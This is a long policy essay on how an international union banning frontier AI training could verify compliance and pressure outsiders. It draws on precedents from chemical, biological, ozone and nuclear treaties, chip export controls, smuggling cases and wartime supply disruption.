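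Much of the banned research can be done without large facilities, so inspectors would have to watch people. They would interview researchers who used to work on banned subjects, track where those researchers found jobs, and place auditors in organisations whose legal work is close to the banned research.

Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers and that about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences. The union would have to conduct 20 interviews every working day to see each researcher once a year, which is manageable. It would need to conduct 280 a day to see every conference attendee.

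Interviews work badly against people who lie well, and a few researchers with a new idea might never be noticed. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) warns that studies of this subject could also help evaders. A government that keeps lists of researchers and their employers could also use those lists against its critics. Scher and colleagues accept that an authoritarian government could abuse elements of their scheme, but argue that an uncontrolled race to superintelligence would concentrate power even more.

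Whistleblowers might reveal what inspectors miss. Under the draft, members may not dismiss, prosecute or threaten anyone who reports a violation in good faith, and secrecy clauses in employment contracts do not apply to such reports. Members must also offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families and help them travel safely.

A large secret project is more likely to be reported by a participant than a small one. If each participant has an independent 1% chance per year of reporting it, a project with 200 people has an 87% chance of being reported within a year, while one with 20 people has an 18% chance. The 1% figure is invented, and it is probably too high for a project whose managers choose staff for their loyalty.

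### Suspected sites inside and outside the union

Once the Executive Council approves a challenge inspection, the member being inspected must grant access within 24 hours. Meanwhile, officials from another member may watch the site and search people and vehicles that leave. Both the accuser and the accused must approve the inspectors. No member has to accept more than 20 such inspections a year, unless the council changes the limit.

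The searches matter because a thousand chips fit into about 125 servers, which a crew could load onto lorries overnight. Power lines and cooling equipment would be harder to remove, so inspectors might still find signs of a data centre, even if they couldn't show what it had been doing. The limit of 20 protects members from harassment, but it means inspectors need good intelligence. If a country had 200 suspicious buildings and inspectors chose among them at random, they would have a 10% chance of visiting the right one in a given year.

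Governments may also hesitate to use their right to demand an inspection. The Chemical Weapons Convention has allowed challenge inspections since 1997, but no government asked for one in its first 25 years. An accuser may have to reveal how it got its information, and it will be embarrassed if the inspectors find nothing.

Non-members, unlike members, have not agreed to register chips, admit inspectors, protect whistleblowers or keep their data centres visible to satellites. The union would have to rely on national technical means (a state's own satellites, signals interception and other remote sensing), suppliers' records of where chips went, and defectors. It could also look for unexplained power use. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), satellites reliably detect data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts (about 10,000 H100s), largely because the cooling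 equipment is distinctive. Satellites may miss smaller ones.

An outsider could disguise even a large site as an aluminium smelter or a desalination plant, both of which use a lot of power. Inspectors could visit every smelter in a member country, but the union would have to judge an outsider's smelters by indirect signs, such as whether they were receiving ore and shipping metal. It might become fairly confident that something was wrong but still lack the proof to persuade a hesitant government to impose sanctions.

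### Chips that go missing in a war

Koopmanschap and Barten work for the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch group that campaigns on threats to human survival. They distinguish between preventing violations at monitored sites, controlling new chips, and finding undeclared chips. They expect the search for undeclared chips to fail first as violations require less computation, and find that existing proposals pay more attention to monitored sites.

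Even in peacetime, public records of AI chips are patchy. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates by Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI, that the world has 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch AI could connect 15.7 million of them to an owner, but identified the data centres that house only about 3 million, or 15% of the total. It looked only for large sites, so a serious effort by intelligence agencies would find many more. Of the 4.5 million chips without a named owner, about 1.1 million are probably in China. The rest belong to smaller companies and unidentified owners.

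A war would make all of this worse. Bombing might destroy a company's records, soldiers might loot data centres, and owners might move their chips to safer places without telling anyone. Even if the union eventually accounted for 99% of the world's chips, about 202,000 would still be missing. If each is as fast as an H100, they could form 202 clusters of 1,000, each able to exceed the training limit in 12 days.

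The missing chips would also be enough for 22 clusters of 9,000 chips, each slightly too small for satellites to find reliably. One such cluster could train the trillion-parameter model from the earlier example in about five months. A cluster of 1,000 would need almost four years, so the union should worry most about the largest clusters that could escape detection.

The loss of sales records would especially hinder the search for medium-sized clusters. The MIRI draft gives the union ten days to find clusters with more than 1,000 chips. If the union needed a hundred days, each hidden cluster could complete eight runs at the limit before anyone found it.

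Many of the missing chips would be harmless because they would be buried under rubble or would lack electricity or the equipment to connect them. AI chips in regular use usually last only a few years, so the problem should shrink if the union controls the supply of new ones. If a fifth of the remaining missing chips failed each year, about two thirds would have failed after five years, though chips in storage would probably last longer.

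However, the union would not know which chips were harmless, and any government could claim that its missing chips had burned. To test such claims, the union could collect manufacturers' sales records, which may have survived in another country, and compare them with serial numbers from the wreckage. Governments that expect to join a union could start exchanging these records before or during the war.

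The union could also pay people to hand in their chips, including broken ones, and promise not to prosecute those who do. At 2025 prices, buying all 202,000 would cost about $6 billion, far less than a major war costs. The offer would mostly attract companies and looters. A government that wanted to keep a secret reserve would not sell it. Unless the country was under occupation, the union would have to find the reserve with that government's cooperation or despite its opposition.

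### The Soviet biological weapons programme

A member can also sign a ban and ignore it. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975, forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, but it created no inspectorate. A government that suspects a breach can complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union helped write the convention and joined it, then greatly expanded its weapons programme. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, an organisation that officially produced vaccines and other medical products. The convention allows work on dangerous microbes for protective and peaceful purposes, so Biopreparat could plausibly explain most of its laboratory equipment. At its height, the whole programme employed tens of thousands of people.

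In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The US government suspected a leak from the plant, but some respected Western scientists found the Soviet account believable. A team led by the American biologist Matthew Meselson could visit the city only after the Soviet Union had collapsed. The team compared the victims' locations with the wind direction and showed in 1994 that the spores had come from the plant.

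Western governments learned how large the Soviet biological weapons programme was mainly from Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad and defected to Britain in 1989. American and British experts visited four sites in January 1991, but their hosts obstructed them and denied having a weapons programme. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme had continued in violation of the Biological Weapons Convention. Russia agreed to further visits, but it never opened its main military laboratories, and the visits stopped in the mid-1990s.

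So many people keeping the secret for about fifteen years is a worrying precedent for anyone who relies on whistleblowers. If each of 30,000 employees had had even a 0.1% chance per year of informing the West, someone would almost certainly have done so within the first year. The real chance must have been much lower. The authorities selected and watched their staff, few of whom could travel abroad, and some employees later said they had assumed the Americans were cheating too. Asylum would have helped only those who could reach a border.

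An AI ban would have one advantage over the Biological Weapons Convention, because a secret training run is easier to detect than a secret anthrax plant, at least while such runs need thousands of chips. Chips come from a small number of factories, whereas a laboratory can grow a large quantity of bacteria from a single tube. Forbidden AI research would be harder to detect, as biological weapons work is, because the people and equipment involved would have legitimate civilian reasons to be there.

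### When inspection makes a country easier to attack

Soviet officials hid their programme because it was illegal, but governments that obey a ban may also have reasons to refuse inspectors. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that monitoring has to reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that its rivals learn how to attack it successfully. Sometimes no amount of monitoring can do both, so the states keep arming even though they would all be better off with a deal. Coe and Vaynman find evidence of this in the arms competition between the world wars, in the Cold War, and in Iraq after 1991.

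Iraq is the most relevant case for a union that inspects a defeated enemy. In early 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the UN inspection system to listen to Iraqi military communications. The targets of the American and British bombing in December 1998 had included units that protected Saddam Hussein. Iraqi officials had complained for years that the inspectors were spies, and the complaint was partly true, though they often made it to hide something.

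Suppose each inspection has an independent 20% chance of finding a violation if there is one, and also adds one percentage point to the chance that a surprise attack on the inspected country would succeed. The country's rival wants at least a 90% chance of catching a violation within a year, which takes 11 inspections. The inspected country will accept no more than five extra points of risk, and five inspections give only a 67% chance of detection. With these invented figures, no agreement is possible, even if neither country intends to cheat. If a better method raised the chance of detection to 40% per inspection without revealing more, five inspections would be enough.

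AI inspections could expose a country to attack and espionage. The register lists the location of every large cluster, and the draft concentrates chips in fewer places, partly so that others can disable them more easily if a member breaks the rules. A government that was recently at war with another member would see the register as a list of targets. Inspectors might also steal a valuable model or learn how the armed forces use AI. These fears would be strongest between rivals that both survived the war intact, since an occupied country has few military secrets left to protect.

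Rivals have sometimes accepted this kind of exposure. Under the START I treaty of 1991, the United States and the Soviet Union gave each other the coordinates of their strategic weapons bases. Neither could have used this information to disarm the other in a surprise attack, because both also had missile submarines at sea whose positions they kept secret. Similarly, a government could be fairly open about its data centres if its defence did not depend on them, but it would be more reluctant if the same computers ran its air defences.

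For sensitive sites, the MIRI draft allows more automatic monitoring and fewer foreign inspectors. Some technical methods could reveal even less. Scher and Thiergart note that a chip could confirm its general location, but not its exact address, by timing signals to a set of distant servers. These chips would need better protection against tampering. Inspectors can be sent into buildings now, but that is the method a recent enemy would fear most. In the meantime, rivals could agree to switch off their most sensitive clusters and let inspectors seal the power supply. Inspectors can confirm that a building has no electricity without learning what its computers used to do. However, the country would lose the use of those computers, and its rival would still know where they were.

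## Trade rules: chips for members, none for outsiders

A country outside the union can refuse inspectors, but it probably has to buy its AI chips from companies in countries that the union would try to recruit first. The union could supply chips only to members, which would give outsiders a reason to join and slow AI projects in countries that stayed out.

The MIRI Technical Governance Team's draft would let members use the union's computing clusters for socially beneficial AI and have rich members help poorer ones with costs. Outsiders could not buy AI chips or the equipment for making them, and members could refuse to import AI services developed in outsider countries. Without an import ban, companies that ignored the rules could undercut those that followed them, and the companies losing business would lobby their governments to stay out of the union.

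Rewarding members with chips can conflict with withholding chips to slow dangerous AI. The union has to send chips to governments that join, even those that joined reluctantly and may cheat. The MIRI draft addresses this by keeping all large clusters at monitored sites, so the safety of sending chips depends on the inspections. The reward also appeals least to the governments that worry the union most, because a country that wants superintelligence values chips mainly for the work the union forbids.

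### The ozone treaty

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, mainly chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, aerosols and solvents. Its trade clause, reproduced in the UN Environment Programme's *Article 4*, bans members from trading the first group of these chemicals with non-members, starting with imports in 1990 and exports in 1993. It also provides for a ban on importing products that contain them. Members must discourage exports of the relevant technology to non-members and may not offer new subsidies, credit or insurance for equipment that would help them produce the chemicals. In the original version, which the UN Environment Programme also publishes, the export ban was narrower and applied only to certain developing countries.

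Two of the treaty's rules would be useful to an AI union. First, members may trade with a non-member if it has submitted data showing that it fully meets the treaty's limits and they agree that it does. A similar exemption would suit Taiwan, which could comply without China having to accept it as a member state. Second, a country that has joined the treaty but not accepted the controls on a chemical counts as a non-member for that chemical. An AI union that kept lowering its training threshold could use the same rule to make members accept each new limit.

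Every country eventually joined the Montreal Protocol. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, reports that members never had to impose the trade restrictions because the threat was enough. A 2015 study by Wagner, cited by Barrett and Dannenberg (2019) in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, gives some statistical support for this. It found that, because of the trade restriction, early ratifications caused other countries to ratify.

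But the treaty had other advantages. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* points to reasonable substitutes for CFCs, strong scientific agreement, and a danger that was easy to explain (skin cancer). Most countries expected to gain more than they spent, and some influential ones had reason to act alone. Barrett adds that the companies that made CFCs were best placed to make and sell the replacements. China and India joined only after rich countries agreed in 1990 to pay poorer countries' costs, and by July 2007 donors had contributed $2.27 billion. Since the payments and the trade restrictions began at about the same time, it is hard to say how much each achieved.

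A ban on dangerous AI would have fewer of these advantages. Experts disagree about the danger, and the leading AI companies have no equally profitable replacement to sell.

The ozone treaty was also better at attracting members than at punishing them. Victor argues in *Enforcing International Law* that the treaty's procedure for handling violations was weak because negotiators left it until they had agreed most of the limits. By then, governments that feared strong enforcement would accept only a soft procedure. Russia openly violated the limits in the 1990s, then changed its behaviour in return for large payments and under threats of trade sanctions from outside the treaty's enforcement system. An AI union would do better to agree on penalties at the start, before any member knows it will break the rules.

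### Trade in chemicals

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997, has to restrict chemicals that also have civilian uses. It sorts them into three lists, called schedules, by how dangerous they are and how much industry needs them. Rautenbach and Kumar's *Chemical Weapons Convention* sets out the trade rules for each schedule.

Schedule 1 covers substances such as sarin that have almost no peaceful use. Members may send them only to other members, for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, and must notify the treaty's secretariat at least 30 days ahead. The recipient may not pass them on. Schedule 2 includes thiodiglycol, which textile makers use in dyeing and weapons makers can turn into mustard gas. The treaty has banned members from trading these chemicals with outsiders since 29 April 2000. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry uses in bulk,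 such as phosgene for plastics. Members may still sell these to outsiders if the buyer's government certifies the quantity, the final user and the purpose, and promises not to resell them.

A union could classify processors in a similar way, reserving the fastest AI chips for members, letting outsiders buy gaming processors with a certificate, and leaving ordinary computer chips unrestricted. It would have to revise the lists as algorithmic progress made weaker chips more useful. It would also need good customs data. The chemical treaty's members have long reported imports and exports that do not match, sometimes because officials use different definitions or because a shipment leaves in December and arrives in January of the next reporting year. Such mismatches could easily hide a smuggled batch of chips.

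The threat of lost trade had some influence in the United States, which had itself proposed the restrictions in 1991 to put pressure on other countries. *Industry strongly supports CWC, says treaty reasonable and effective*, a White House fact sheet reprinted by the Federation of American Scientists, cites an industry estimate that American companies could lose $600 million a year in sales if the country stayed out of the treaty. The White House was campaigning for ratification, so it had reason to choose an alarming figure. Chemical companies supported the treaty during a long fight in the Senate, which approved it days before it came into force.

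Elsewhere, the effect of the trade rules is harder to see. Feakes reports in *Getting Down to the Hard Cases* that 40 states were still outside the convention in 2003, three years after the Schedule 2 ban began. By 2007 only 12 were. In between, the members adopted an action plan under which officials visited governments, ran regional seminars and helped draft national laws. Many of the late joiners had small chemical industries and had not got round to ratifying.

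In 1997 Israel decided not to ratify the Chemical Weapons Convention, although it knew that the trade restrictions might hurt its chemical industry. It distrusted its neighbours and probably feared a challenge inspection at a nuclear site. Syria joined in 2013, when the United States was threatening to bomb it for using sarin, and later used chemical weapons again. According to the Arms Control Association, the convention now has 193 members, and Israel has signed but not ratified it. Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have not signed.

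Trade restrictions seem to have worked on governments that cared about commerce and had no strong military reason to stay out. An AI union would also want to influence some governments that think their survival depends on AI, and Israel's decision suggests these governments would accept losing trade.

### Nuclear suppliers

Nuclear exporters learned early that a buyer can turn a peaceful import to military use. In the 1950s, Canada supplied India with a research reactor, and the United States supplied heavy water for it. India promised to use both peacefully, but it took the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear explosion from that reactor.

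The main exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which published common export rules in 1978. At first, a buyer outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty could import equipment for an inspected power station while running an uninspected plant elsewhere. In 1992 the group began requiring most buyers to open all their nuclear facilities to inspection.

Several important outsiders joined the treaty in the same decade, including South Africa in 1991, Argentina in 1995 and Brazil in 1998. Access to foreign technology was one attraction. But South Africa's government was also preparing to give up power. In Argentina and Brazil, elected civilians had replaced the generals, and the two countries had already agreed to inspect each other's nuclear sites.

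India did not join the treaty. It adapted the Canadian reactor design, built more reactors itself at a slower pace, and tested nuclear weapons again in 1998. In 2008 the suppliers exempted it from the full-inspection rule at the urging of the United States, which wanted better relations with a large democracy next to China. The exemption restored India's access to nuclear trade after 34 years. An AI union should expect similar pressure to make exceptions, because a large outsider is also a large customer and a potential ally.

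The suppliers' rules are voluntary, and each government decides how to apply them. China sold Pakistan more reactors after joining the group, claiming an earlier agreement allowed the sales. Governments have also used broader sanctions against nuclear programmes, and these sanctions do not depend on suppliers alone.

### When a threat of lost trade is credible

Barrett, an economist who studies environmental treaties, argues that a treaty has to persuade states to join, persuade them to comply, and require them to change their behaviour substantially. Designing a treaty that does one or two of these is easy. He thinks the Kyoto Protocol on climate change failed at all three. A country that exceeded its emissions limit was supposed to make up the excess, plus 30%, in the next period. But it could demand a generous limit for that period as a condition of taking part, or exceed the limit again.

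Trade rules are easier to enforce because the injured country punishes the violator itself. In 2002 the United States imposed steel tariffs that the World Trade Organization ruled illegal. The European Union prepared to retaliate with tariffs on goods including citrus fruit from Florida, a closely contested state, less than a year before a presidential election. President Bush withdrew the steel tariffs before the European ones took effect.

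The ozone treaty's threat to cut off trade with outsiders was similarly credible because carrying it out protected the members themselves. If members had kept trading CFCs with outsiders, factories would have moved abroad and members' sacrifices would have achieved little. A ban on importing AI services from outsiders has the same advantage, since it makes moving abroad less profitable for AI companies.

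An AI ban would make it more expensive for the union to refuse to sell chips to outsiders. When chips are scarce, chipmakers lose little from such a refusal because they can sell the same chips to members. Under a ban, demand inside the union would fall because companies could no longer use huge clusters to train frontier models. Chipmakers would then have unsold stock and a strong reason to ask for exceptions.

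Barrett also warns that severe punishments are often less credible than mild ones, and that countries may retaliate against a punishment they consider illegitimate. Members afraid of being punished may weaken the treaty's obligations. If the penalties apply only to outsiders, a government can avoid them by joining and then cheating. A union would have to be willing to cut off chips to members that cheat too, even a member that makes chips.

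### A tipping point

Suppose that staying out gains a state 2% of its national income, because it can keep developing AI that members have given up, and that losing all access to chips and AI services would cost it 4%. If the cost rises in proportion to members' share of the world's supply, s, exclusion costs 4% × s, and joining pays when

4 × s > 2

so members must control more than half the supply. At a share of 30%, an outsider loses 1.2% and is better off staying out. At 70%, it loses 2.8% and should join. These figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones.

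Each supplier that joins increases what the remaining countries lose by staying out, so membership can keep growing on its own once members control more than half the supply. Below that point, members can also start to leave, each departure making others more likely. Countries that produce no chips or AI services do not add to the members' share of supply, so the order of recruitment matters. A union of the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and the United States would have more influence over chips than a union of a hundred other countries.

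Barrett and Dannenberg build a more general model in which countries choose whether to join an agreement that supplies a public good (something everyone benefits from, whoever pays) and puts tariffs on outsiders. If imposing the tariffs neither helps nor harms the members, their model gives the same tipping point as the calculation above. If outsiders retaliate, a successful agreement becomes harder to reach. In the AI example, suppose that losing all trade with outsiders would cost a member 1% of its income, again in proportion to the share of supply that outsiders hold. Joining then pays when

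4 × s − 2 > 1 × (1 − s)

which means that members need 60% of the supply instead of 50%.

Retaliation is a realistic worry. In September 2025 the United States extended its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, many of them Chinese. In October China announced much tighter controls on rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. After Trump and Xi met at the end of that month, both governments suspended these measures for a year.

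Even when everyone would gain from a large union, governments may hesitate to be among its first members. Barrett and Dannenberg tested this in a laboratory by letting groups of players vote on whether to link trade to a public good. In one version, a single vote imposed the link on everybody. In another, the link took effect only if the number of votes passed the tipping point. Players attempted the link more often under the first rule, but under the second they succeeded more often and were better off overall. A union could copy the second rule by starting its chip embargo only once ratifying states controlled, for example, 60% of supply. Early members would then avoid a costly embargo that was too small to work.

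Governments have used participation thresholds before. The Institute of Directors' *How to Enforce Climate Agreements with Trade Measures*, a reprinted commentary by Barrett and others, describes one in the Kigali Amendment, which extended the ozone treaty to a group of powerful greenhouse gases. It also cites MARPOL, an agreement on oil pollution whose standards now cover more than 99% of the oil that ships carry. As more coastal countries refused to admit substandard tankers, owners had more reason to build tankers that could enter any port. Chipmakers might similarly put the union's security features in every chip if most of their customers required them.

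### What a rival supplier does to the threat

If a chip producer stays out of the union and sells to other outsiders, the simple calculation is too optimistic, because it assumes that every outsider suffers in proportion to the union's share of supply. A producer that makes a tenth of the world's chips could supply all the chips a small country needs.

Let r be the rival's share of world chip output and d the outsiders' combined share of world chip demand, including the rival's own. If the outsiders divide the rival's chips in proportion to their demand, each gets r/d of what it wants and loses 4% × (1 − r/d) by being excluded. Joining is worthwhile only while d is greater than 2r.

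If the rival makes 10% of the world's chips and outsiders account for 40% of demand, outsiders get a quarter of the chips they need. They lose 3% of their income, more than the 2% they gain by staying out, so joining is worthwhile. But each country that joins leaves more chips for the remaining outsiders. Once outsiders account for only 20% of demand, they get half of what they need and lose 2%, so joining no longer benefits them and the union stops growing. If the rival makes 25% of the chips, the union stops growing at half of world demand.

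Each country would like the others to join the union while it stays out, a situation game theorists call chicken. A country that can make its own AI chips would have even less reason to join, since it could charge high prices to customers who can't buy chips elsewhere. The union should therefore try hardest to recruit such countries, even if it has to offer them seats on the council.

### Who makes AI chips

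Few countries could be the rival today. The MIRI Technical Governance Team describes a chip supply chain in which a few companies control each main stage. China is the only country outside the American alliance system that is seriously trying to replace them all.

| Stage | Main suppliers | China's position at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia and other American companies | Huawei designs usable AI chips |
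| Lithography | ASML (Netherlands) | A prototype of the most advanced kind of machine, which had not made working chips |
| Fabrication | TSMC (Taiwan) | SMIC makes less advanced chips with older machines |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (United States) | CXMT is several years behind |

Lithography uses light to print circuit patterns on silicon. Shorter wavelengths print finer patterns, and ASML is the only company that sells machines using extreme ultraviolet light. Each machine fires a laser at droplets of molten tin to produce the light, then directs it with very precise mirrors because ordinary lenses would absorb it. TSMC uses these machines in a process with hundreds of other steps to make processors designed by companies such as Nvidia. Workers then mount each processor beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which supply data fast enough to keep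 it running.

A country that wanted to make its own chips would need all of these stages. Lithography machines are probably the easiest point of control, because ASML sells only a few dozen of the advanced ones a year and they can't run for years without its servicing. Each machine is also the size of a bus, so installing one secretly is much harder than hiding thousands of smuggled chips in a warehouse.

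The MIRI Technical Governance Team concludes that if the United States, China and their close allies all joined, outsiders would find it very hard to make state-of-the-art AI hardware. The chips they already had would also wear out and become obsolete. This conclusion depends heavily on China joining, because otherwise it could supply itself and perhaps others with chips that were slower but good enough for many forbidden projects.

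### What American export controls have achieved

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and the Netherlands and Japan have restricted sales of chipmaking equipment. These controls were meant to keep China technologically behind rather than to pressure it into joining an agreement, but they are the best available evidence on how a chip embargo works.

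For a few months in 2025 the United States also had a rule like "chips for members". In January the departing Biden administration divided the world into three groups. Eighteen close partners could buy AI chips freely, most countries faced a limit, and China, Russia and other adversaries could buy none. Nvidia objected, as did governments in the middle group, which included some NATO allies. The Trump administration cancelled the rule in May, before companies had to comply, so nobody knows whether it would have changed other countries' behaviour.

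American policy on selling chips to China also changed repeatedly. In April 2025 the government stopped sales of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had weakened to meet earlier limits. In the summer it allowed them again in return for 15% of the revenue. In December Trump said Nvidia could sell China the much faster H200 if the government received 25%. If a union's largest supplier bargained over chips in this way, outsiders might reasonably wait for a better offer. China told its companies to avoid some of the chips that America allowed them to buy, because it wanted them to use Chinese ones.

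Smuggling also weakened the controls. In June 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because smugglers leave few records. The Financial Times reported that buyers in China obtained at least $1 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips in three months of 2025.

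Court cases show how chip smuggling works. In December 2025 American prosecutors described a network that exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips, and whose workers replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a fictitious company. Another case involved shipments through Malaysia and Thailand. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people linked to an American server maker with diverting servers to China through a company in Southeast Asia and using dummy machines to deceive auditors. These cases involve intermediaries in countries that were free to buy the chips, so a union would need customs officers and inspectors inside its member states as much as at its borders.

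Smuggling on this scale matters much more for a ban than for a technological race. A country with millions of chips gains little from 140,000 more. But a cluster of 1,000 chips could complete a run forbidden by the MIRI draft in about 12 days. Even the lowest estimate of chips smuggled in 2024 would be enough for ten such clusters, and the central estimate would be enough for 140. Smugglers could also sell to non-state groups.

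An outsider may not need to import chips, because it can rent them over the internet. When monitoring members' data centres, the union would therefore have to identify remote customers as well as count chips.

The Chip Security Act, which members of both parties introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would require exporters to include a way of verifying the location of advanced chips and to report any sign that a customer had diverted them. Nvidia opposed compulsory tracking but developed optional software that could estimate a chip's location. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned the company over suspected tracking and remote shutdown features in its H20 chip, which Nvidia denied building. Location checks may help the union enforce its embargo, but they may also make outsiders more determined to buy chips elsewhere.

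### Chinese production

Estimates of China's AI chip output vary widely. Jeffrey Kessler, a senior US Commerce Department official, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Bloomberg reported in September that the company planned to make about 600,000 of its leading model in 2026. Some of Huawei's earlier chips used silicon made by TSMC, a Taiwanese company. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) reported that TSMC had made more than two million pieces of silicon for Huawei's AI processors after intermediaries hid that Huawei was the customer.

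Chinese companies want more AI chips than Huawei can make, so China would have few to export for now. That helps the union influence third countries. It helps much less against China itself, because a forbidden run requires far fewer than 200,000 chips, even if each is slower than an H100.

People disagree about whether export controls have sped up Chinese chip production. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that they give Chinese chipmakers a protected home market. Supporters of the controls reply that China had been trying to replace foreign chips for years before 2022 and would have continued anyway, and that the equipment controls have slowed it down. Both could be right, because the chip controls may help Huawei sell its chips by reducing foreign competition, while the equipment controls keep it from making enough of them. A union would therefore have a stronger case for withholding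 chipmaking equipment from outsiders than for withholding finished chips, although outsiders could use finished chips immediately.

### What a war would leave

The chip supply chain is concentrated partly in Taiwan, which is also one of the most likely places for a major war to begin. Bloomberg Economics estimated in 2024 that a war over the island would cost about $10 trillion, or 10% of world output, in the first year, largely because of lost chip supplies. It put the cost of a blockade at about half that.

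A CSIS war game published in 2023 simulated a Chinese invasion of Taiwan 24 times. In most rounds, the United States, Taiwan and Japan defeated the invasion but lost dozens of ships and hundreds of aircraft, and Taiwan was left without electricity or basic services. Chip factories need constant power, very pure water and supplies from abroad, so they might stop working even if no bomb hit them. Boston Consulting Group and the American chip industry's trade association estimated in 2021 that replacing Taiwan's contract chipmaking capacity elsewhere would take at least three years and $350 billion. That estimate assumed peacetime, when companies could order equipment normally.

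If the chip factories were destroyed, the union would find it easier to stop large AI projects, because nobody could buy many new chips and old ones would gradually fail. But it would find it harder to recruit members, because it would have little to offer a government that joined. The surviving chips would also become more valuable, which would encourage owners to hide them and smugglers to steal them.

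Destruction could also give a rival supplier far more influence. Suppose that before the war, the union's future members make 80% of the world's chips in Taiwan and 10% elsewhere, and a rival makes the other 10%. If Taiwan's factories are lost, the union and the rival each make 10% of the old total. The rival's share of world production rises from 10% to 50% without it building anything. In the simple tipping example, an outsider stops gaining by joining the union at exactly that share.

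An invader might instead capture the factories, but it would struggle to run them. TSMC's chairman, Mark Liu, said in 2022 that an invasion would make them inoperable, because they depend on constant contact with suppliers in Europe, Japan and the United States. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML and TSMC could disable the most advanced machines remotely. The scholars Jared McKinney and Peter Harris suggested in 2021 that Taiwan should threaten to destroy the factories itself, to make an invasion less attractive. A union that included the Netherlands and Japan could still withhold parts and chemicals from the invader. However, captured engineers and equipment might help the invader improve its own factories.

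Duplicating chip production elsewhere would do the most lasting damage to the union's leverage. Governments are already paying for factories in safer places, and in October 2025 TSMC's plant in Arizona produced its first silicon wafer for Nvidia's Blackwell chips, though it still relied on Taiwan for the final packaging. During a war, governments would spend much more. In 1914 the British blockade cut Germany off from Chilean nitrate, which it needed for explosives and fertiliser, so German companies rapidly expanded a new and expensive process for making nitrogen compounds from air. Other countries adopted the process after the war, and Chile lost its hold on the market. AI chips are far harder to make than nitrates, so copying them would take longer, but governments in a long war could have both the time and the money to do it.

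How the war ended would determine who owned the remaining chip factories. A victor that occupied a rival's territory could license or close the factories there, and would need trade rules only for neutral countries. If the war ended with two hostile blocs that each made their own chips, neither could threaten the other with exclusion. Each could still pressure smaller countries, but those countries could buy chips from the other bloc unless the two agreed on a common embargo.

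## How the nuclear non-proliferation regime has dealt with outsiders

For more than fifty years, governments have tried to stop countries from getting nuclear weapons, using not only trade restrictions but also inspections, security guarantees, sanctions, sabotage and bombing. Those countries include some that never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, one that left it, and several that joined and cheated.

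### The treaty's bargain

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) came into force in 1970. Members that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) may keep their weapons but must not help others get them. All other members promise never to acquire any. In return, the treaty recognises their right to civil nuclear technology, and every member promises to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. A member can leave on three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests.

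About 190 states have joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States and Russia have dismantled most of their Cold War warheads, but all five nuclear members still have arsenals and none has set a date for giving them up. Other members have complained about this for decades, yet nearly all have stayed in the treaty. Most either never wanted nuclear weapons or had an ally that already had them.

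The IAEA checks compliance through safeguards. Each member without nuclear weapons must declare all its nuclear material. Inspectors then weigh and sample it, compare the results with the operator's accounts, and leave seals and cameras behind. They try to check the most dangerous material about once a month, because a government could turn it into a bomb within weeks. After inspectors missed Iraq's secret programme in the 1980s, the IAEA drew up the Additional Protocol in 1997, which lets inspectors visit undeclared places at short notice. Members can choose whether to accept it.

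If the IAEA's board votes that a country has broken its safeguards agreement, the agency's Statute requires the board to report this to the Security Council. The five states with a veto there are the same five that the NPT allows to have nuclear weapons.

### Israel, India and Pakistan

Israel, India and Pakistan never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), so they did not break it by building nuclear weapons. French engineers helped Israel build a reactor and an underground plutonium plant at Dimona from the late 1950s. President Kennedy pressed Israel to admit American visitors, but the teams that came in the 1960s never found the plutonium plant. In September 1969, President Nixon and Prime Minister Golda Meir reached an unwritten understanding that Israel would not test or announce its weapons and the United States would stop pressing it to sign the NPT. Israel still neither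 confirms nor denies having them.

India was excluded from nuclear trade for much longer than it was punished for its 1998 nuclear tests. The United States imposed sanctions that May but lifted most of them within about three years.

American policy towards Pakistan depended largely on how much the United States needed its help. Pakistan began its nuclear programme after losing a war to India in 1971. The metallurgist A. Q. Khan brought home centrifuge designs from the Netherlands, and China helped with the weapon itself. The United States cut off most aid in April 1979. The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December, and by 1981 the United States was offering $3.2 billion to Pakistan, the main supply route for the Afghan resistance. A 1985 law made aid conditional on the president certifying each year that Pakistan had no nuclear device. Presidents Reagan and Bush certified this until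 1990, the year after Soviet troops left Afghanistan. Pakistan tested weapons two weeks after India in 1998, and the United States dropped its sanctions in 2001, when it needed Pakistan's help with another war in Afghanistan.

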